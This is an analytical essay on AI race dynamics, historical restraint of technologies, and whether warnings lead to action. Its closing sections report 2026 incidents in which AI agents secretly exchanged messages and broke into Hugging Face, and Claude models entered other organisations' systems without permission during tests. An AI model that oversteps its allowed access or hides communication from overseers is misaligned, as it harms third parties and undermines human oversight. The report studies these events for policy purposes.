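Most of these models have only two players, and more players usually make restraint harder. In Grace's game with p = 0.5, a player must be 80 per cent sure that nobody else will build for restraint to be in its own interest. If it has four independent rivals, and one builder is enough to spoil the pause, it must be about 95 per cent sure that each will hold back.

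*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh) offers a partial exception. Its argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, but only if every firm sees every decision immediately and is certain that all the others are rational.

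Treating a country as one player also leaves out the competition within it. Roussel and colleagues point out that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, so a government may make a choice that helps it win the next election but harms the country later.

Most of the models also assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose one player in Grace's game thinks p is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The less worried player builds whatever the other does, because its p is below 0.45. The more worried player knows this and builds too, because its p is below 0.9. A modest disagreement is therefore enough to start a race that one player considers more likely than not to destroy everything. The worried player can avoid the race only by convincing the other that the danger is greater, or by coming to believe that p is above 0.9 and dropping out.

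A different model, by Grace, gives a worried player more reason to choose safety. Each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the value of one side's safety work also reaches the other. In one case, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival is putting everything into speed, and a player that puts everything into safety is certain to come second. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning with a less safe one. This assumes that the rival uses the research, and that the player cares about the world's future and not only its own position, which may not be true of a company that answers to shareholders.

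Fudenberg and Koh also treat the speed of safety research as fixed. If researchers need to study the most advanced models to make progress, as Bostrom expects, then slowing down could slow safety research too, and pacing would be worth less than their figures show.

The largest omission from these models is harm to other people. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, although Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they took losses to society into account. In Grace's game, adding a loss of 100 units to bystanders wouldn't change the thresholds.

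A penalty would change that by lowering the thresholds. If a court or regulator made each builder in Grace's game pay 4 units, they would fall from 0.45 and 0.9 to 0.25 and 0.5. Two companies that put the chance of disaster at 0.3 would no longer build regardless of what the other did. They would be in a trust game, and if they came to expect restraint from each other, they could keep to it without further enforcement. But the penalty would have to apply to both. If only one company faced it, the other would still build regardless, and at a 0.3 chance of disaster the company facing the penalty would do better to build too and pay it.

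## What earlier technologies show about restraint within countries

In Grace's game, a penalty on every builder can turn a race into mutual restraint. We have to look to history to learn whether real societies impose such penalties when the gains are large. The useful cases are ones where we know roughly how large the gain was, who would have received it, who bore the risk, and who stopped the technology, how, and for how long.

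AI Impacts has studied three cases in detail: nuclear power; solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere; and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Three other cases show different aspects of restraint. Researchers paused their own work on recombinant DNA. One scientist broke the rule against heritable gene editing, which changes sperm, eggs or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. The American government is now undoing its ban on supersonic passenger flight over land.

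| Technology | Who stood to gain | Who bore the risk | Who held it back, and how | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Electricity customers, people breathing coal smoke | People near the plants | Voters in Italy, the government in Germany, safety regulators in the United States | Italy since 1990; few new American plants since 1978 |
| Solar geoengineering | Most countries, through less warming | Everyone | Climate scientists and environmental groups, by opposing research | Since the 1970s, now weakening |
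| Challenge trials | People waiting for a vaccine, vaccine makers | Volunteers | Ethics boards and health agencies | Slowed since 1974 |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, later drug companies and patients | Laboratory staff and the public | The researchers, then the agency that funded them | Seven months, then strict rules for a few years |
| Heritable gene editing | Families with inherited disease, fertility companies | The children and their descendants | Legislatures, criminal courts and scientific bodies | One known breach, in 2018 |
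| Supersonic flight over land | Airlines and their passengers | People under the route | The American aviation regulator, with a speed limit | Since 1973 |

### Nuclear power

The United States never banned nuclear power. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, but the movement that grew from such protests never won a national vote against nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the safety requirements that priced out new plants, and it changed some of them while plants were half built. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

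Heninger estimates what the United States loses by not using more nuclear power. If nuclear plants replaced coal for 20 per cent of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, customers would save $16 billion a year. The switch would also avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and about 20,000 deaths from air pollution.

These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. The $20 saving requires American builders to cut their costs to roughly South Korean levels, which are about a quarter as high. The plants also have to replace coal. If they replaced natural gas, customers would save almost nothing and the lives saved would fall to about 2,000 a year. Gas had already overtaken coal in the American supply by 2022, so these figures probably overstate the gain now.

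The effects of Germany's choice are easier to estimate, because it closed plants that were already running. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to shut them all. Heninger cites a study which found that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 deaths. The benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year.

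Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 said the closure was a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and it started planning new reactors. In 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. So a limit on a technology can survive a government that wants to end it, at least when voters have the final say.

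France instead expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, and now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. It adopted the plan without a public or parliamentary debate. Italy imports some of that electricity, so its own restraint has required less sacrifice than it appears.

### Geoengineering and the missing experiments

The gap between cost and benefit is much wider for solar geoengineering. A companion study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as lower solar power output and possibly poorer harvests might cost another $100 billion a year or less. These estimates are uncertain, partly because opponents have stopped the experiments that would improve them.

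Until 2006, publishing on solar geoengineering was taboo, and journals carried one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with a paper, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments were harder to start. AI Impacts counted two attempts to release particles in the stratosphere between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Harvard researchers had planned one of them, SCoPEx, which was postponed indefinitely in April 2021, according to Santa Clara University's *An Ethical Evaluation of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*.

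The people who have held back geoengineering have little formal power. Most climate scientists oppose it, and funding agencies tend to follow their advice. When a team proposes an experiment, a few environmental groups, often working with indigenous groups, persuade advisory committees and governments to refuse it. Large countries then decline to use the technology because nobody has shown that it is safe.

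Heninger considers two other explanations for the restraint and finds both insufficient. One is that geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but those efforts are already far from what a rational government would do. The other is the lack of international rules, but their absence has not often stopped large countries from pursuing their interests.

This restraint may not last. By June 2026 private companies such as Stardust were developing the technology, and critics in CleanTechnica (2026) complained that these firms had no legal duty to submit to public scrutiny. A taboo among climate scientists influences a company with its own investors much less than it influences people who need grants and the respect of other climate scientists.

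### Challenge trials and who gets the blame

An ordinary final-stage vaccine trial gives thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and waits for some of them to fall ill. A challenge trial needs far fewer people and takes about two months. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought the covid vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials.

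The estimate is probably too high because it spreads the pandemic's harm evenly over 25 months. When Heninger compares deaths before and after the vaccines arrived, gaining two months saves only about 20,000 American lives, though he thinks both figures are underestimates. The calculation also assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, but according to the study itself, these typically take 12 to 18 months and at best about eight.

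He attributes the delay to incentives. In 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, Congress created institutional review boards to decide whether medical research is ethical. If a board approves a study that goes wrong, its members may become infamous. If the study leads to a great discovery, the scientists get the credit. And if the board blocks a good study, hardly anyone finds out, because nobody can name the patients it would have saved. Boards also don't have to justify their decisions, and researchers can't appeal. A board that wants to avoid trouble will therefore reject too many studies.

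A recent case in China shows that researchers can be punished when an approved trial goes wrong. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that a hospital ethics committee in Shanghai had approved the study without enough safety evidence. After the child's death, the authorities fired the two lead researchers and disciplined several other people. The case also suggests that ethics committees are not always too cautious. A committee has a reason to approve a trial that its own institution wants, and Chinese hospitals can test some new therapies with only a local review. The number of such trials has grown quickly.

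Ethics boards also had less influence on whether covid challenge trials went ahead than the AI Impacts account implies. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces what happened at each organisation that considered one. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they had no plans for a challenge trial. The American government had put over $18 billion into vaccines, and the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary trials gave an answer by November. Johnson & Johnson, which was further behind, paid to have a strain of the virus made and then found it didn't need it.

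The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, was sceptical of infecting volunteers from the start. Rosenheck thinks it had more to lose than a company did, since a volunteer's death could have damaged public trust in vaccines and in science generally. The agency faced the same lopsided blame as a review board. British officials, by contrast, granted £33.6 million for a programme that infected its first volunteers in March 2021. By then, a healthy young person's estimated risk of death was 1 in 250,000.

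Challenge trials are also more common than people tend to think. AI Impacts counted at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, but *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* found 308 studies from 1980 to 2021, with 15,046 participants. In the studies that reported on serious harm, it affected 0.2 per cent of volunteers. Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, still call their use "relatively sporadic", and suggest that a lack of steady investment, as well as ethical worries, may explain this. AI Impacts exaggerated in *Muddling Along* when it said regulation had almost eliminated these trials.

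### Scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he held off when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would use DNA from animal viruses. Berg later said that everyone complied.

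In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how research on recombinant DNA should proceed. They agreed that most of it could resume under precautions matched to the risk. For the riskier experiments, scientists would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for everyone it funded. No epidemic came out of the laboratories, tests of the bacteria were reassuring, and the agency loosened the rules substantially starting in 1979.

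AI researchers often cite Asilomar, which shows that a field can stop quickly without a law. But the moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted only seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment. In 1974 nobody was selling anything made with the technique, and the researchers knew one another and mostly depended on the same few public funders. The federal rules did not bind companies that entered the field later, such as Genentech, founded in 1976, although these companies generally said they would comply.

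The limit on heritable gene editing has lasted much longer, and a more public breach seems to have made the rules stricter. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, to protect them from HIV. He went to prison for three years. According to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*, China changed its criminal law in 2021 to cover breaches of gene-editing ethics. Japan followed in July 2026 with a law that sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who implants an edited embryo, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026).

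Some people are now trying to reopen the question of gene-edited pregnancies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American startups that were considering them in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says she hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban that keeps the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments.

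The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) is a joint appeal by three organisations to pause the creation of gene-edited babies. Their members sell or study gene therapies for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business, so they have a commercial reason for caution as well as an ethical one.

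South Africa's rules on heritable genome editing are unsettled. Its research ethics council included a section on the practice in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates called for wider consultation. A national meeting in October 2026 was still discussing whether to allow heritable editing at all, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

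This limit has done most families little harm so far. Many couples who carry a disease gene can use IVF and choose an embryo without it. That doesn't work for everyone. NPR spoke to a couple who had found only one healthy embryo after several rounds and then lost the pregnancy. But the restricted technique would have to become much safer before it was a better option than embryo selection for most people. If companies offered enhanced children rather than disease prevention, demand could be far greater. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo fears that clinics would then open wherever the rules are loosest.

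### A ban that technology overtook

In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States because of sonic booms. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, traces the decision to surveys in which the public complained about noise. The harm was immediate and obvious, and it fell on millions of people who would never buy a ticket, while the benefits went to airlines and passengers who wanted faster flights.

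The FAA said at the time that it might change the rule as aircraft improved. In June 2025 President Trump ordered it to repeal the ban by 3 December that year, but the agency missed the date and published a proposal only in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The proposal would let an aircraft fly at any speed if the boom reaching the ground was no stronger than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The agency aims to finish the rules, including new ones for take-off and landing, by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). By then the ban will have lasted more than half a century.

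The FAA proposes to replace a limit on speed with a limit on the harm that speed used to cause, so an airline that can avoid the harm could fly faster. Environmental groups still object, but the change is a reasonable example of a limit that ended because the reason for it had weakened.

### How a limit on use slows development

Makers usually get cheaper at producing something the more of it they have produced. Economists often describe this with a learning curve,

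C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b),

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b measures how fast the makers learn. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that is about 0.8, so the cost falls by a fifth.

Suppose an industry has built 100 units and would go on to build 1,600 in total. Over those four doublings, the cost of each unit falls to 41 per cent of its starting level. If a regulator's requirements limit the total to 125, the cost falls only to 93 per cent. Each unit then costs more than twice as much as it would have, before counting the cost of meeting the requirements. Buyers choose something else, so the industry builds still less.

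AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that society held back nuclear power. Early American reactors became cheaper, as new technologies usually do, until about 1970, when rules and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and made it hard to test new designs on a small scale. Other countries did not make up for the lost progress. China later built an experimental molten salt reactor that produces 2 megawatts of heat, compared with 7 megawatts for an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969.

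It is hard to know how much of the rise in costs this explains. AI Impacts' study finds that construction costs have risen since 1970 in most countries, with South Korea the exception, and some of those countries went on building a lot of reactors. *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that nuclear power never got much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. Some of the difference probably has nothing to do with regulators, since nuclear plants are large construction projects and solar panels are made in factories.

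The same loop can work through knowledge instead of cost. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. Limits that allow research seem less likely to last. Biologists kept working under the Asilomar precautions and soon had evidence that the risk was lower than they had feared. The FAA gave special permits for supersonic test flights, and in 2025 Boom Supersonic flew an aircraft whose boom did not reach the ground. Laboratory work on human embryos is legal in many countries, and the startups' main argument is now the newer tools that gene-editing research has produced.

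### Who could have kept the gain

All these sums are what society as a whole gave up, but a company or government decides based on what it would gain itself, which was often a small fraction of the total.

| Technology | Estimated gain to society | Estimated gain to a single actor |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | $46 billion a year and about 20,000 lives, if it replaced coal | Some part of the $16 billion saved on electricity |
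| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Covid challenge trials | $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion in the United States, for two months saved | Perhaps billions for Pfizer or Moderna |

A large country would gain between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total benefit from geoengineering. Coastal cities could protect themselves about as cheaply with levees, and oil companies would barely break even. AI Impacts is inconsistent about vaccines. According to its case study, Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by finishing two months earlier, but according to its overview, it is doubtful that either could have captured the value, because demand was not changing that quickly.

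The overview says the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that nobody can say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. That seems right, and it matters a great deal for the argument that societies hold back valuable technologies. A utility that doesn't build a reactor because it would lose money is being prudent, even if the country is worse off without the reactor.

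Governments are a partial exception, because they exist partly to secure gains that no company can collect. They pay for public health and subsidise solar panels. The German government gave up billions of dollars a year on its citizens' behalf. That was restraint in the full sense, although the ministers lost nothing and pleased many voters.

The recent history of nuclear power is a rough test of this idea. Technology companies now want huge amounts of electricity for AI and can pay for it. Jamison (2026), in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, reports that some of the largest have suddenly embraced reactors. The AI Now Institute, in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, objects that officials are using a supposed race with China to justify discarding Cold War safety thresholds. If so, one of the most durable limits on any technology began to weaken when a few rich buyers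 could keep the benefit for themselves.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI looks more like supersonic flight or gene editing than like the three AI Impacts cases, because companies expect to make money from it, though the sums in AI are vastly larger. When AI Impacts wrote its overview, annual funding for AI was about $100 billion, so it could describe the value at stake in its cases as large by comparison. Goldman Sachs' forecast for American AI investment in 2026 is nearly $600 billion. The historical cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would turn down that much money. They are better evidence about governments and regulators, who have turned down large gains that would have gone to other people.

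Whether regulators would do the same for AI depends on how legislatures set them up. An agency that must approve each model before its release, and gains nothing when the model sells, would probably be as cautious as an American ethics board, and some of its refusals would be mistakes. AI Impacts suggests studying ethics boards as a model for AI safety. The Shanghai case is a warning against putting review committees inside AI companies, where they would answer to an employer that wants the release.

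Norms among scientists will be harder to use to restrain AI than they were for geoengineering. That taboo worked at an early stage, when a handful of people were interested and nobody's career depended on the field. AI already has a very large body of research and thousands of people who have built careers on it. Gene editing may be a better guide, because patients can buy treatments that edit their own cells, while changes that children would inherit are forbidden. A society could likewise accept most AI and forbid a particular practice, such as letting models build their successors without human checks. But the line between ordinary and forbidden AI research would be much easier to dispute than the line between a blood cell and an embryo.

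AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear power or supersonic flight. Anyone can see a nuclear plant being built, and people under a supersonic plane can hear its boom. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a powerful model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Tracking the chips helps an inspector find the building but doesn't show what the machines inside are doing.

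A limit on selling AI may also slow its development less than limits on reactors slowed nuclear power. Utilities learned to build plants by building them for customers, while AI companies can keep learning by using their systems internally. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much a limit on deployment would hinder the development of dangerous systems, though it would at least cut the companies' revenue.

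None of these limits stopped everyone. Some countries built reactors while others closed them, and He Jiankui edited embryos although almost everyone in his field thought it was wrong. The limits were still worth having, because two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, and any harm from the edited embryos was confined to a few children and their families. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If that is true, a rule could fail completely even if most developers obeyed it.

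## Whether warnings, accidents and public worry lead to action in time

If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, limits imposed after the first disaster would come too late. People would have to act on warnings instead, and in some well-known cases they have taken most of a century to do so.

### Dangers that people knew about for decades

American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924 five men died of lead poisoning after working at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. New York City and several other places quickly banned the fuel. At a conference held by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in the streets. The makers suspended sales while a committee examined drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good reason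 for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. American regulators did not begin to limit lead in petrol until 1973. The ban on selling it for cars took effect in 1996, 71 years after the doctors' warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The deaths in New Jersey prompted action very quickly, but the committee looked for the wrong kind of harm. The plant workers had taken in enough lead to kill them within days. Exhaust fumes gave everybody a small dose for years and harmed children most, which the committee couldn't have found by studying grown men for a few months. Even in the 1970s, health was only part of the reason for limits on lead in gasoline. Lead also ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust.

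Action on asbestos took even longer. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers. Britain brought in dust controls for some factories in 1931. In 1960, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after someone breathes in the fibres. Britain banned the most dangerous kinds in 1985 and the rest in 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma in the hundreds of thousands.

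In both cases the harm appeared long after the exposure, and nobody could trace a particular illness to a particular sale. Meanwhile an industry was earning money and customers had come to depend on the product. The gradual loss of jobs, skills and political influence that some people expect from AI would be similar, since no single release would cause it.

The European Environment Agency collected cases like these in two reports, both titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 report drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies, including asbestos and the collapse of several fisheries. The 2013 report added cases on mercury, leaded petrol and second-hand smoke. It urged policymakers to respond faster to warnings, particularly when a new technology is spreading on a large scale.

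The agency mostly chose cases in which the warnings had turned out to be right, so a sceptic might suspect it of ignoring false alarms. For the first report, the agency looked for precautions that had later proved unnecessary, but found no examples strong enough to include. It suggested two for future study, the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the effort to fix the Y2K computer bug. A chapter in the second report, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear ones, according to PreventionWeb.

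That is good evidence against the idea that governments often regulate imaginary dangers, because people had already offered these cases as examples of it. But the other 84 dangers weren't necessarily all real. Scientists may still disagree about some of them, and when a precaution removes a substance from use, nobody can find out how much harm it would have done. The count also leaves out warnings that governments ignored and that came to nothing, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a new warning is to be right. A precaution against a real danger can also do more harm than good, as the ban on strep A vaccine trials probably did.

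### Accidents that changed policy quickly

Governments have often acted much faster after a visible accident or scandal.

| Event | Earlier warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study, exposed in 1972 | A health service employee had objected since 1966 | The study ended that year, and Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 | New rules on training and control rooms, and an industry inspection body |
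| Chernobyl, 1986 | A reactor of the same type had partly melted near Leningrad in 1975 | Soviet engineers modified such reactors, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The plant's owner had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres | Germany decided within three months to close all its reactors |

In each case somebody had noticed a problem years earlier and warned people with the power to act, but they did nothing until the public found out. After the Ohio incident, an engineer at the company that built both American reactors urged it to warn plants that used its reactors, but it had not done so when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread their instruments and cut off cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. At Tuskegee, Peter Buxtun complained inside the US Public Health Service for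 years without stopping the study, which ended within months of a newspaper story about it.

Hindsight makes the pattern of ignored warnings before disasters look stronger than it is. Investigators search for them only after a disaster, and plants that never had an accident may have ignored just as many.

Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of trials that deliberately infect volunteers still cite Tuskegee. AI Impacts offers two explanations. People may cite memorable events because they help win arguments, whatever their real reasons for opposing a technology. Or the events may have changed what happened to the technology. Both are probably true to some extent. Germany had extended the lives of its reactors only months before Fukushima, so the accident clearly changed its policy. But the long halt in building American nuclear plants began around 1978, a year before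 Three Mile Island, so that accident could have prolonged the halt but not started it.

An accident is easier to remember than a rising death rate because it has a name, a date and a place. Officials can probably ignore a danger nobody has heard of without being criticized, but they would be blamed for allowing a second Chernobyl. Some accidents also lead to new laws and agencies, whose staff keep enforcing the rules after the public has stopped thinking about the accident.

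The response to an accident may have little to do with its cause, though. Chernobyl's reactor had a design fault that made it unstable at low power, and its control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. AI Impacts thinks the disaster made a strong case for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Italy closed plants that did not have the Soviet design. The Soviet Union modified its reactors and kept running them, and the last one at Chernobyl operated until 2000.

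Germany has no coast exposed to tsunamis like the one that flooded Fukushima, but Angela Merkel argued that because the accident had happened in a technically advanced country, she could no longer trust experts' estimates that such events were too unlikely to matter. That lesson is reasonable, though it applies to many technologies besides nuclear power.

### Warnings about AI before 2026

Many experts had warned about AI by 2023. That March, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Roussel and colleagues, polling at the time found that about 60 per cent of people supported the six-month pause.

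No pause followed. Elon Musk, who had signed the March letter, founded xAI a few months later. Experts were divided, and the letter's critics thought the danger was distant or exaggerated. But support from most of the public and many prominent researchers did not delay any leading company.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* summarises an independent review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took roughly a week to find out.

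Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, then disclosed similar incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

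Anthropic reported three of its four cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, in which one of its models had entered a stranger's computer system in January. It had gone unnoticed at Anthropic for about seven months. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the company found nothing else as serious.

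In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two tendencies in its models, which sometimes reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion and were sometimes willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in published documents about earlier models, so the problem, like the stuck valve in Ohio, was on record before the accident.

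### What companies and lawmakers did next

The incidents are the closest AI has come to a warning shot, a visible accident that shows a danger before it reaches its worst form. Many people acted in the following months, but some had other reasons for doing so.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach | OpenAI paused model training for a time | Altman said that the breach forced the pause |
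| 23 July | Two House members introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems | OpenAI had disclosed the breach two days earlier |
| August | Anthropic changed its security and alignment practices | It announced the changes as a response |
| 12 September | Amodei called for a slower pace | He cited the breach, and also AI's growing role in building AI |
| 15 September | Ten House members of both parties asked for quick legislation | Their letter named the incidents |
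| September | Six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump | It came after both the incidents and Amodei's call |
| 1 October | Two senators had introduced a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents | The bill covers this kind of harm |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model | Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it |

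The incidents clearly caused OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's August changes, because each company said so and changed the work that had gone wrong. They probably also helped cause Amodei's September call. Their role in the November delay is less clear. WSOC-TV quotes Amodei as saying that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", but he wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, the two areas that Anthropic blamed for the incidents.

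The incidents may mostly have given members of Congress an opportunity to act on ideas they already had. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had probably been considering the idea for their 23 July bill already. More bills followed. One would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Another, by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senators of both parties also sent OpenAI questions about its breach (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

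The ten House members wrote that Congress had a chance to respond "to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that in the same week, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and the House began its recess a day early, not to return until after the November elections. Trump also argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window for legislation before the elections was "essentially shut".

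In September, companies instead signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits, but leaves room for later regulation (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), while the White House had given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The warning reached Congress within days, but more than four months later lawmakers were still discussing how to respond.

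The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill from Lieu and Moran, might also not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. It would require developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

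A shutdown switch would also have done little about Anthropic's January incident, because nobody knew there was anything to shut down, and better monitoring of tests would have helped more. The ten House members addressed the problem more directly when they criticised the companies' testing and objected that the companies choose which incidents to report.

### What the polls measured

The incidents barely changed what Americans as a whole say about AI, at least on the questions pollsters asked both before and after.

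| Question | Before the disclosures | After the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI moving too fast? | 63% said "too quickly" (Pew, February) | 64% said "too fast" (AP-NORC, September) |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% said more harm (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% said more harm (Quinnipiac, September) |

The figures in the first row come from different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also reports that 16 per cent were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, covered in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The Quinnipiac figures are easier to compare. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) gives the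 March sample as 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the September sample as 1,202 adults, with a margin of 3.5 points. A change of two points is well within those margins.

Worry about AI has been growing for years, apparently without an accident to cause it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64 to 71 per cent in two years.

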